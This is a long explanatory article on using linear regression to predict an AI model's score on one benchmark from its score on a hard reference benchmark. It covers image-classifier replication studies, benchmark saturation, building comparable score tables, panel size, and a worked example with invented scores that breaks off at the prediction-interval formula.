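# Predicting Benchmark Scores from One Hard Reference Benchmark: Linear Regression Across AI Models and Its Limits

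## Predicting one benchmark from another: the idea and its origins

An AI benchmark is a standardized test, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be chemistry questions, photographs to label, or bugs to repair in real software. A model's benchmark score is usually its accuracy, the percentage of tasks it got right, so a model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly scores 80%.

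Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. If the correlation is strong enough, a model's known score on one benchmark can be used to estimate its unmeasured score on another.

Estimating a benchmark score can save the money and time needed to run the test. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) say that evaluations can cost up to thousands of dollars and take up to several days. Developers now report 40 or more benchmark results when they release a model, and they will have run many of the same tests repeatedly during training to compare versions. Estimates can also fill in missing scores, and most scores are missing. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, they found scores for 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks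 with few results, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with scores for only 23.3% of the pairs. Someone who wants to compare two models on a test will often find that one of the scores does not exist. Some models cannot be tested at all, because the developer has announced a few scores but not released the model, or because the model has not been built yet.

Running a benchmark provides information that a predicted score cannot. As Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out, it shows where a model fails and can give signs that the model saw the questions during training.

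### The method

The method uses a model's score on one benchmark, the reference benchmark, to predict its score on another, the target benchmark. It starts with a set of models that have scores on both, called the model panel. Each model is a dot on a chart, with its reference score on the horizontal axis and its target score on the vertical axis. Linear regression, a standard procedure, finds the straight line that runs closest to the dots. For a new model with a reference score but no target score, the predicted target score is the height of the line at its reference score.

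Each dot represents a whole model, just as each dot in a teacher's plot of physics marks against mathematics marks represents one pupil. A panel of 30 models therefore gives 30 data points, even if each benchmark contains ten thousand questions. Adding questions makes each dot's position more exact but does not add dots. The line also can't be used to predict results on individual questions, such as which bugs a model will fail to fix.

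People test models that are famous, recent or easy to obtain, so the models are not the random sample that textbook formulas for a line's uncertainty usually assume. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented in their table. Models also come in families with the same developer, similar training data and similar design, so 30 models may provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones would.

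### New tests for old models

The best-known early lines of this kind came from work on a different question, whether rising scores in image classification reflected real progress. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet for everyone to use, as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts. By the late 2010s, they had been tuning image classifiers (programs that name the object in a photograph) against the same public test images for almost ten years, so the rising scores may have reflected only a closer fit to those particular images.

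The two benchmarks that mattered most were CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet and set off the deep learning boom, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. A year later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both benchmarks. They returned to the original image sources and followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, ending with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran 34 existing CIFAR-10 models and 67 existing ImageNet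 models on the new images.

Every model did worse. The drops ran from 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the drops were orderly. The ranking of the models hardly changed (none of them moved more than five places on either benchmark), and a straight line summarized the relation between old and new accuracy:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
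- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The multiplier is the slope, which is how many points the prediction changes for each point on the reference benchmark. The number subtracted at the end is the intercept, the predicted score for a model that scores zero on the reference benchmark.

The line closely predicts the scores of some ImageNet models. One version of the network Inception v4 scored 80.2% on the old images, so the line predicts 1.11 × 80.2 − 20.2 = 68.8% on the new ones, which matches its measured score. ResNet-50, another widely used network, scored 76.1% on the old images. The line predicts 64.3%, and the measured score was 63.3%. The line is much less accurate for models with very low scores. The weakest model in the set, a pre-neural-network method, scored 21.2% on the old images and 15% on the new ones, but the line predicts about 3%. Recht and colleagues left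 the three models of this older type out of their main chart, and found that a straight line fits the whole range much better after the percentages are rescaled. The CIFAR-10 line can't extend to very low scores either, since its intercept is minus 72.7%, which no model can score. It describes only models between 83% and 98%.

Both slopes are greater than 1, which settled much of the original worry. If later models had owed their gains to over-tuning on the old test, those gains should have shrunk on new images, but they grew. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76). For ImageNet, the slope's confidence interval was 1.07 to 1.19.

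Recht and colleagues suspected that scores fell because their new images were slightly harder, and they had good evidence that small choices in selecting images affected scores. They asked at least ten online workers per image whether it showed the object in its label, then built three versions of the new ImageNet test according to how many workers agreed. Models lost 11.8 points on average on the version that best matched the original in worker agreement, but gained 2.1 on the version with the most clear-cut images. A straight line fitted the old and new scores well for all three versions.

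Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a flaw in the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is, so some unclear images got high agreement by chance and entered the new test as if they were clear. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, agreement averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The height of a fitted line therefore applies only to one exact version of the target benchmark. A small change in how the test is put together can shift every prediction by several points, even if the scores still fit a line just as closely.

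Recht and colleagues also sketched how such a line could arise. Suppose each model has a single skill level, s, and the difficulty of the images in a test follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that a model's chance of labelling an image correctly is the standard normal cumulative distribution function of its skill minus the image's difficulty. Applying the inverse of that function to the model's accuracy removes the limits at 0 and 100% and gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1). A second test has a different μ and σ but the same s, so the rescaled scores on the two tests are linearly related. They offered this as an illustration and explicitly cautioned against taking it as the true explanation.

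### How far the pattern reaches

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the evidence well beyond two benchmarks and their close copies, with more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 test runs. The study trained many different models on the same data, tested each on data like the training data and on data that differed in some way, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The models ranged from modern neural networks to much older methods, such as labelling an image by its nearest match in the training set. Some of the results appear below. R² is the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. All the figures refer to rescaled percentages.

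| Reference test | Target test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same ten classes, images from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The 2019 rebuild (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
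| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line. In the satellite case, the fit is very close even though the two tests cover different periods and the target score counts only the region where the model does worst.

The pattern had clear exceptions. In one dataset, models judge whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the target test used slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so the reference score was close to useless. Random speckle added to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, with an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the speckle the same statistical texture as the images.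 They could explain some of these cases with a simplified mathematical model, but left open the general question of which pairs of tests will show a linear relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) have since shown, in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, that the relation can reverse. With enough mislabelled training data and enough irrelevant features for a model to learn, the models that do better on the familiar test can do worse on the shifted one.

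The line a model followed also depended on its training data. On the wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models that were not. Miller and colleagues also tested other ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without any CIFAR-10 training, and these formed a separate line too. They therefore limited their main conjecture to models trained on the reference benchmark's training data.

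### From the same task to different tasks

Today's use of the method differs from this work in two ways, both of which make the earlier results less applicable. First, the models compared today are mostly large language models, and they share no training set. Each developer assembles its own and seldom publishes it, so Miller and colleagues' conjecture does not cover them. The second and larger difference is in the tasks. In the image studies, the reference and the target posed the same task, such as naming the animal in a photograph, on different data. A fit between language-model benchmarks may use scores on graduate-level science questions to predict scores on repairing faulty software, where the material, the form of the answer and the marking all differ.

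Image research gives mixed evidence on whether ImageNet results carry over to other tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 ImageNet models on each of six practical problems, including detecting eye disease in retinal photographs and disease on cassava leaves. Scores seemed to rise strongly with ImageNet accuracy across all 19 models, but among those above 70% on ImageNet, the slope was at most about 0.05 on four of the six problems, so ten more points on ImageNet corresponded to about half a point or less. Scores on the retinal images could still improve, since extra training data and altered copies of the images raised them where newer network designs had not. A 2019 study led by Kornblith found steady gains on twelve other datasets, but all twelve consisted of images scraped from the web, as ImageNet does.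 However, in *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, and found that they ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

For language models, the links across tasks look stronger than Fang and colleagues' results might suggest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a strong correlation between SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH-500. That is encouraging, but the image studies are not evidence for it, so anyone who fits a line to such scores or relies on one has to ask three questions again. First, how many points is the line usually wrong by? Second, does it hold because the two benchmarks draw on the same ability, or only because both scores rose as models became bigger and newer? Third, will it hold for the next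 model, which is not in the panel and may have been trained in a way that none of the others were?

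## Choosing the reference benchmark and collecting comparable scores

The reference benchmark should be hard enough that the strongest models in the panel still get clearly different scores on it. The regression predicts each model's target score from its reference score alone, so if five models all score about 96% on the reference benchmark, their predicted target scores will be nearly the same, even if their actual target scores differ widely.

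GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, was once that hard. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that GPT-4 scored 39% when the test was new. In October 2026, the top three entries on the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard, run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, scored 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%. Each question is worth about half a point, so first and third place are two questions apart. A score of 96% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is how much it would typically vary with a different set of similar questions, so the order of the top three could easily be luck.

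### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than its standard error. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, a gap of only about 0.3 standard errors, and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the gap was 11.4 points and the index is 0.22.

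Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had already reached that level, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

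The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so the 500 questions of MATH-500 count as about 22. With the usual formula, MATH-500's index would be 0.14 instead of 0.92, and the count would be below 29. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated is more trustworthy than the count, because it changed little when they tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, while only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands.

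Models can also bunch together well below the maximum score. The top five models on LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, were about one point apart at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it makes a benchmark just as useless for telling those models apart. Someone choosing a reference benchmark should check the spread of scores in the panel as well as the top score.

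### The cost of a hard reference

On a very hard test, weaker models all score near zero. When Humanity's Last Exam was new, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Grok 2 3.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) warns that small changes so close to zero are not strong evidence of progress. A line fitted to these four models would have to predict all their differences on the target benchmark from reference scores that span only 1.9 points.

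Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a more extreme case. It gave five AI models 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. If this were the reference benchmark, four of the five points would have a reference score of zero, and the position of the fifth would largely determine the slope.

The right difficulty for the reference benchmark depends on the models in the comparison. A set of the newest large models needs a harder benchmark than a set that includes small or old models, and no single benchmark will distinguish well between the models in both sets. The relationship between two benchmarks' scores also curves near either end of the scale, so a straight line can fit poorly even when the models' scores still differ.

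### Three candidates

Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath are hard benchmarks that people use to compare leading models. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, which covers more than a hundred subjects. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of a larger science test. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, contains original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current version.

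| | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,500 | 198 | 338 (295 in Tiers 1–3, 43 in the harder Tier 4) |
| Subjects | Over 100, with an emphasis on mathematics | Biology, physics, chemistry | Mathematics |
| Answer format | 76% short exact answers, 24% multiple choice with five or more options | Multiple choice with four options | Exact answer, often a whole number |
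| Score from guessing | At most about 5% | 25% | Close to 0 |
| Errors | Experts disputed about 15% of answers in an audit | Probably few, judging by the top scores | Version 1 had errors in 42% of problems, which version 2 addressed |
| Top score | 55.5% (August 2026) | 96.3% (October 2026) | 98% on Tier 4 (September 2026) |

The top score for Humanity's Last Exam comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. The top score for Tier 4 comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, where OpenAI calls the tier saturated. Two of the 43 problems in Tier 4 are public and normally don't count. Each of the other 41 is worth about 2.4 points, so a model that solves 40 of them scores 97.6%.

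The guessing rate affects how to read a score. A model that guesses every answer will get about 25% on GPQA Diamond, so the useful part of the scale runs from 25% to 100%, and 62.5% is halfway up it. Guessing almost never works on FrontierMath. A mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer had to be one exact number of about 20 digits or more, though Epoch AI describes the format more loosely.

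Errors in the answer keys of very hard benchmarks can go unnoticed for a long time because even experts struggle to check the questions. Epoch AI once re-reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. The benchmark's June 2026 update corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues had experts audit a sample of 200 questions and estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

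Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 (sometimes only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores) and left 689 as uncertain. They then tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. Every score rose, with gains from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro (40.4% to 48.2%) to 11.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 (24.9% to 36.4%), but no model overtook another. The errors had mostly lowered all the scores by similar amounts, which changes the intercept of a fitted line much more than the slope. These results call for some caution because the team works at Alibaba, which makes one of the seven models, and used AI models to help check and repair the answers.

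GPQA Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. The best model scores 96.3%, matching the answer key on all but about seven questions. The key can therefore contain few wrong answers, unless the model learned them during training.

Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that existing models could answer. It tested each submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested text-only submissions on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. It kept a free-form question only if every model got it wrong, but allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since that could be a lucky guess. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

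Phan and colleagues say that the low early scores were therefore "partially by design". The models used to filter the questions scored above zero mainly because their answers vary from one run to the next. Their scores probably understate their ability compared with models not used in the filtering. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8%, while o3-mini, a smaller model from the same developer that was not used in the filtering, scored 13.4% at its high setting. This gap is consistent with the filtering having lowered o1's score but doesn't prove it, since o3-mini's lead came largely from mathematics and it may have been better at mathematics.

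In a scatter plot, the filter models sit too far to the left. They are also among the weakest models in most current panels, so they pull the low end of the line to the left and make the slope too shallow. The simplest remedy is to leave them out, or at least to fit the line with and without them. GPQA Diamond has less of this problem because its questions were selected by how people did on them.

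For a panel of leading models in late 2026, Humanity's Last Exam is the best of the three references because it has the most questions and the most headroom. GPQA Diamond is more useful for a panel of older or smaller models. One search for the most useful predictor benchmarks selected Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond first. FrontierMath Tier 4 has too few problems and too little headroom, and it covers only mathematics. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason to check whether FrontierMath scores relate differently to other benchmark scores for OpenAI's models.

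### Building the score table

The score table has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, plus columns that record where each score came from. The steps are:

1. Write down each model's exact version, developer and release date. Treat two releases with the same name as separate models.
2. Choose one setting for each benchmark and keep to it: the reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers), the tools it can use, the prompt, the number of attempts and the benchmark version.
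3. Take all the scores on a benchmark from one evaluator if possible, and record the evaluator and the date.
4. Where a model appears at several settings, keep one row.
5. Leave missing scores blank, and note the reason if it is known.
6. Fit the line only to models that have both scores.

Leaderboards often break the fourth rule. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 held both second and third place on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, with 54.9% at maximum effort and 54.4% at the next setting down. Counting both would make the panel look larger without adding a model. First place went to Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so that entry is not quite a single model's score.

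When Epoch AI combines benchmarks into an overall index, it instead takes each model's highest score across settings to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This is reasonable, but it favors models that have been tested more times, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. A fixed setting is better for predicting a score at a particular setting.

Scores on the same benchmark can come from very different setups. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system for mathematical research solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the first version of Tier 4. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, without the developers seeing them. But the system used its own tools and could generate unlimited text, whereas Epoch AI's standard test for version 2 stops a model after a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The 48% is therefore not comparable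 with scores from the standard test.

It should not go in the same column as scores from version 2 either. Epoch AI estimates that 40% of the Tier 4 problems in version 1 had errors, and rescales the scores so that 60% becomes the maximum. On that scale, 48% becomes 80%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026 and adjusted earlier scores, so tables from December 2025 and February 2026 could show different scores for the same model. Some evaluations of the lower tiers used 180 problems and others 290. For Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 text-only questions. That may matter less, since the launch scores of models that could take both the full and text-only versions differed by less than half a point.

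### Reported and independent scores

Developers' own scores are often the only ones available, so using one evaluator is not always possible. Epoch AI checked how reliable these scores are on GPQA Diamond by comparing them with its own results for eight models, each from a different developer.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
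| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the reported scores averaged only 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. The comparison could not have detected small exaggerations. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a reported score would have had to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be significant. The comparison covered only one model per developer and one simple multiple-choice test. Reported scores could differ more on tests with tools or long tasks, where developers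 have more choices to make.

Accurate scores can still distort a fit if they come from different setups. Suppose six models have reference scores of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and each model's target score without tools would be 10 points above its reference score, so the true slope is 1. Now suppose the only target scores available for the three strongest models come from their developers, who let the models use tools, which added 10 points. The fitted slope rises to 1.26. For a new model with a reference score of 70 and no tools, the line predicts 94 instead of the correct 80. R² is still 0.99, so the problem is visible only in the column that records each score's setup.

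Selective reporting is harder to spot, because the evidence is missing from the table. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on announcements of AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Developers likewise choose which benchmark scores to publish. Akhtar and colleagues list incomplete and selectively reported scores among the limits of their data.

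Suppose, for example, that the true line is again the reference score plus 10, and that two models have each of the reference scores 20, 40 and 60, one 10 points above the line and the other 10 points below. With all six models, the fitted slope is 1. If the developer of the weakest model doesn't publish its target score of 20, the slope falls to 0.79, and the prediction for a new model at 20 on the reference rises from 30 to 37. The line then describes models whose results were good enough to publish. Gaps do less harm when their cause is unrelated to the score, such as a model's release before the benchmark existed, so the table should record the reason for each gap. Filling a gap with an estimate from another line and then fitting to it adds no evidence and can make the fit look better than it is.

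### How many models are enough

Even when two benchmarks each have many scores, few models may have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table covers 84 models and is only 23.3% full. If the gaps were random, two typical benchmarks would share 84 × 0.233², or about 4.6 models. Popular benchmarks share many more, which is another reason to choose a popular one as the reference.

Five shared models are too few for a reliable fit. A line can always pass through two points, so only three of the five are left to test the fit, and one unusual model can change the line substantially. Five models with unrelated scores will show a correlation (r) of 0.8 or more about one time in twenty, so someone who tries twenty target benchmarks and keeps the best fit should expect to find a correlation that strong by chance.

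The table below gives the uncertainty for different panel sizes, calculated with standard formulas. The middle column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation when the measured correlation is 0.9. The last column gives the half-width of the 95% prediction interval at the middle of the panel, as a multiple of the typical residual.

| Shared models | True correlation if measured r = 0.9 | Prediction interval, either side |
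|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 3.5 × |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 2.4 × |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 2.2 × |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 2.1 × |

With five models, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with almost no relation between the two benchmarks. Adding models makes the estimate more precise, and most of the improvement comes by 20 models, which is a sensible minimum. With 30 or more, some can be held back to test the regression line. These formulas assume that the models are independent, so a panel of 20 should include models from several developers. The models' scores on the reference benchmark should be spread across the range in which the line will be used.

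## Fitting the line: slope, intercept, correlation and prediction interval

The table below gives invented scores for ten models, A to J. Ten are enough to show every step of a fit, though a real panel should have at least 20. The scores are whole percentages so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. The reference benchmark is a 2,500-question exam about as hard as Humanity's Last Exam. One target is a 198-question science test that is nearly saturated, like GPQA Diamond. The other is a coding test on which models can still improve a lot, like SciCode, which has 288 programming tasks.

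| Model | Reference (x) | Science (y) | Coding (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 74 | 30 |
| B | 18 | 82 | 28 |
| C | 22 | 80 | 40 |
| D | 25 | 87 | 36 |
| E | 28 | 85 | 50 |
| F | 31 | 91 | 44 |
| G | 34 | 92 | 43 |
| H | 38 | 90 | 55 |
| I | 43 | 94 | 64 |
| J | 47 | 95 | 60 |
| **Mean** | 30 | 87 | 45 |
| **Standard deviation** | 10.71 | 6.75 | 12.18 |

The scores are invented, so the slopes and correlations below are not findings about real benchmarks. But their sizes are realistic. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5* reports scores of 45.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, 93.5% on GPQA Diamond and 55.8% on SciCode for that OpenAI model.

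Anyone repeating this with real models can take all three columns from one evaluator. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes running every model with the same prompts and the same rules for temperature (how much randomness goes into the answers) and answer length. The version of the exam still needs checking, because Artificial Analysis' overall index now uses the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond, and in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released an updated version of HLE-Rolling, a fork of the exam in which harder questions have replaced some easy ones. Scores on these versions belong in separate columns.

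### Calculating the line

A line has the equation ŷ = a + b·x, where x is a model's score on the reference benchmark, ŷ is its predicted target score, a is the intercept and b is the slope. Each model's residual is its actual target score minus ŷ. The standard method, least squares, chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring keeps positive and negative residuals from cancelling out. It also makes one residual of 10 points count as much as four of 5 points, so a single badly mismeasured model can shift the line a lot.

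No trial and error is needed, because the best a and b follow from a few sums. For the coding test:

1. **Take the means.** The mean reference score is x̄ = 30 and the mean coding score is ȳ = 45.
2. **Measure the spread.** Subtract the mean from each score, square the differences and add them up. This gives S_xx = 1,032 for the reference and S_yy = 1,336 for coding. Dividing by n − 1, which is 9, and taking the square root gives the standard deviations, s_x = 10.71 and s_y = 12.18.
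3. **Measure how the scores move together.** For each model, multiply its distance from the reference mean by its distance from the coding mean. Model A is 16 below one and 15 below the other, so its product is 240. The ten products add up to S_xy = 1,092.
4. **Calculate the correlation.** r = S_xy / √(S_xx · S_yy) = 1,092 / √(1,032 × 1,336) = 0.930.
5. **Calculate the slope.** b = r · s_y / s_x = 0.930 × 12.18 / 10.71 = 1.058.
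6. **Calculate the intercept.** a = ȳ − b · x̄ = 45 − 1.058 × 30 = 13.3.

The products in step 3 are positive for models that are above average on both tests or below average on both, and negative for the rest. Model E, for instance, is 2 points below the reference mean but 5 above the coding mean, so its product is −10. When such mismatches are common, the sum and r are both small.

For the science test, S_yy is 410 and S_xy is 603, and the same steps give the middle column below.

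| | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, b | 0.584 | 1.058 |
| Intercept, a | 69.5 | 13.3 |
| Correlation, r | 0.927 | 0.930 |
| R² | 0.859 | 0.865 |
| Residual standard deviation, s | 2.7 | 4.8 |

In Excel and Google Sheets, the built-in functions SLOPE, INTERCEPT, CORREL and RSQ give the first four rows, and STEYX gives the last. SLOPE, INTERCEPT and STEYX take the target scores first and the reference scores second. Reversing them produces a different line with no error message.

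### What each number means

The **slope** is the difference in score that the line predicts between two models whose reference scores are one point apart, which is 1.06 points on coding and 0.58 points on science. A developer who raises one model's reference score by a point, perhaps by training it on similar questions, won't necessarily raise its coding score by 1.06 points.

With ten models, the slope estimates are also imprecise. The standard error of a slope is s/√S_xx, which is 0.15 for coding. The 95% confidence interval for the coding slope is 0.72 to 1.40, so coding scores could rise either faster or slower than reference scores. For science, the interval is 0.39 to 0.78.

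The **correlation** measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. It has no units, so it would be the same if the coding test were marked out of 20. But it depends on which models are in the panel, and usually rises when they differ more in ability.

**R²** is the square of r when the line has a single reference benchmark. For coding, the squared distances from the mean add up to 1,336 and the squared residuals add up to 180.5, so the line accounts for 86.5% of the squared variation. An R² of 0.865 does not mean that 86.5% of predictions are right, or that they are usually within 13.5% of the truth.

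The **residual standard deviation** is roughly the size of a typical miss, in points on the target benchmark:

s = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2)) = √(180.5 / 8) = 4.8

The divisor is n − 2 because the calculation has already used the data to choose two numbers, a and b.

For someone who wants to predict scores, s is much more useful than r. The two correlations in the example are practically the same, but the typical miss is 2.7 points on science and 4.8 on coding. The difference arises because coding scores are more spread out to begin with. Apart from a small correction for the number of models, s equals s_y · √(1 − r²), so the correlation only gives the miss as a fraction of the original spread. That fraction falls slowly:

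| Correlation, r | Typical miss, as a share of the target's standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 14% |

With a correlation of 0.7, the regression's typical error is only 29% smaller than the error from predicting the average score for every model. Even at 0.9, the typical error is nearly half the standard deviation of the scores.

### Reading the intercept

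The intercept is the predicted score for a model that scores zero on the reference benchmark. The weakest model in the example scores 14, so the science intercept of 69.5 is an extrapolation well below the data, and the table doesn't show whether the relationship stays linear there.

On real tests, the relationship probably doesn't stay linear down to a reference score of zero. GPT-4o scored only 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, yet *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) lists it at 53.6% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get about 25%. An intercept of 69.5 is therefore not the science score of a model with no ability.

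The intercept is also imprecise, even if the relationship is linear. For coding, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 24. A small error in the slope tilts the line around the middle of the data, and at zero that error is multiplied by 30. Two good fits to similar panels can therefore have very different intercepts and still give nearly the same predictions for actual models.

It is often clearer to write the line around the means:

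ŷ = ȳ + b · (x − x̄)

For coding, this is 45 + 1.058 × (x − 30). The line is the same, but the constant, 45, is now the predicted score of an average model in the panel, which the data do support. The intercept is needed only to set the line's height.

### Why slopes cannot be ranked

A slope is measured in target points per reference point, and a point doesn't mean the same thing on every test. The slopes of 1.06 for coding and 0.58 for science therefore don't show that coding is nearly twice as sensitive to general ability.

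The slope depends on the target benchmark's scale as well as on the strength of the relationship. If the science test is multiple choice with four options, an evaluator might rescale the results so that 25%, the score expected from guessing, becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100. The gaps between models would then grow by a third and the slope would rise from 0.58 to 0.78, even though the models' answers had not changed. Some targets are not percentages. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 1,360 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work that Artificial Analysis scores with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A slope of 20 on that scale could easily reflect a weaker relationship than a slope of 0.5 on a percentage scale.

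Dividing each score by its benchmark's standard deviation removes the units, and the slope becomes r, because b · s_x / s_y = r. A model one standard deviation above the mean on the reference is then predicted to be 0.93 standard deviations above the mean on either target benchmark. A weakness of this comparison is that the standard deviations are calculated from these ten models and would change with a different panel.

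Saturation also flattens the slope, because the best science scores have little room left to rise. The residuals already show slight signs of this. Models D, F and G lie above the science line, while A and J, the models at either end, lie below it. A curve would fit these scores better than a straight line.

### Predicting a new model

Suppose a new model, K, scores 40 on the reference and nobody has run it on the other two tests. The fitted lines predict 87 + 0.584 × 10 = 92.8 for science and 45 + 1.058 × 10 = 55.6 for coding. Each prediction needs a range around it to be of much use.

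The 95% prediction interval is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S_xx)

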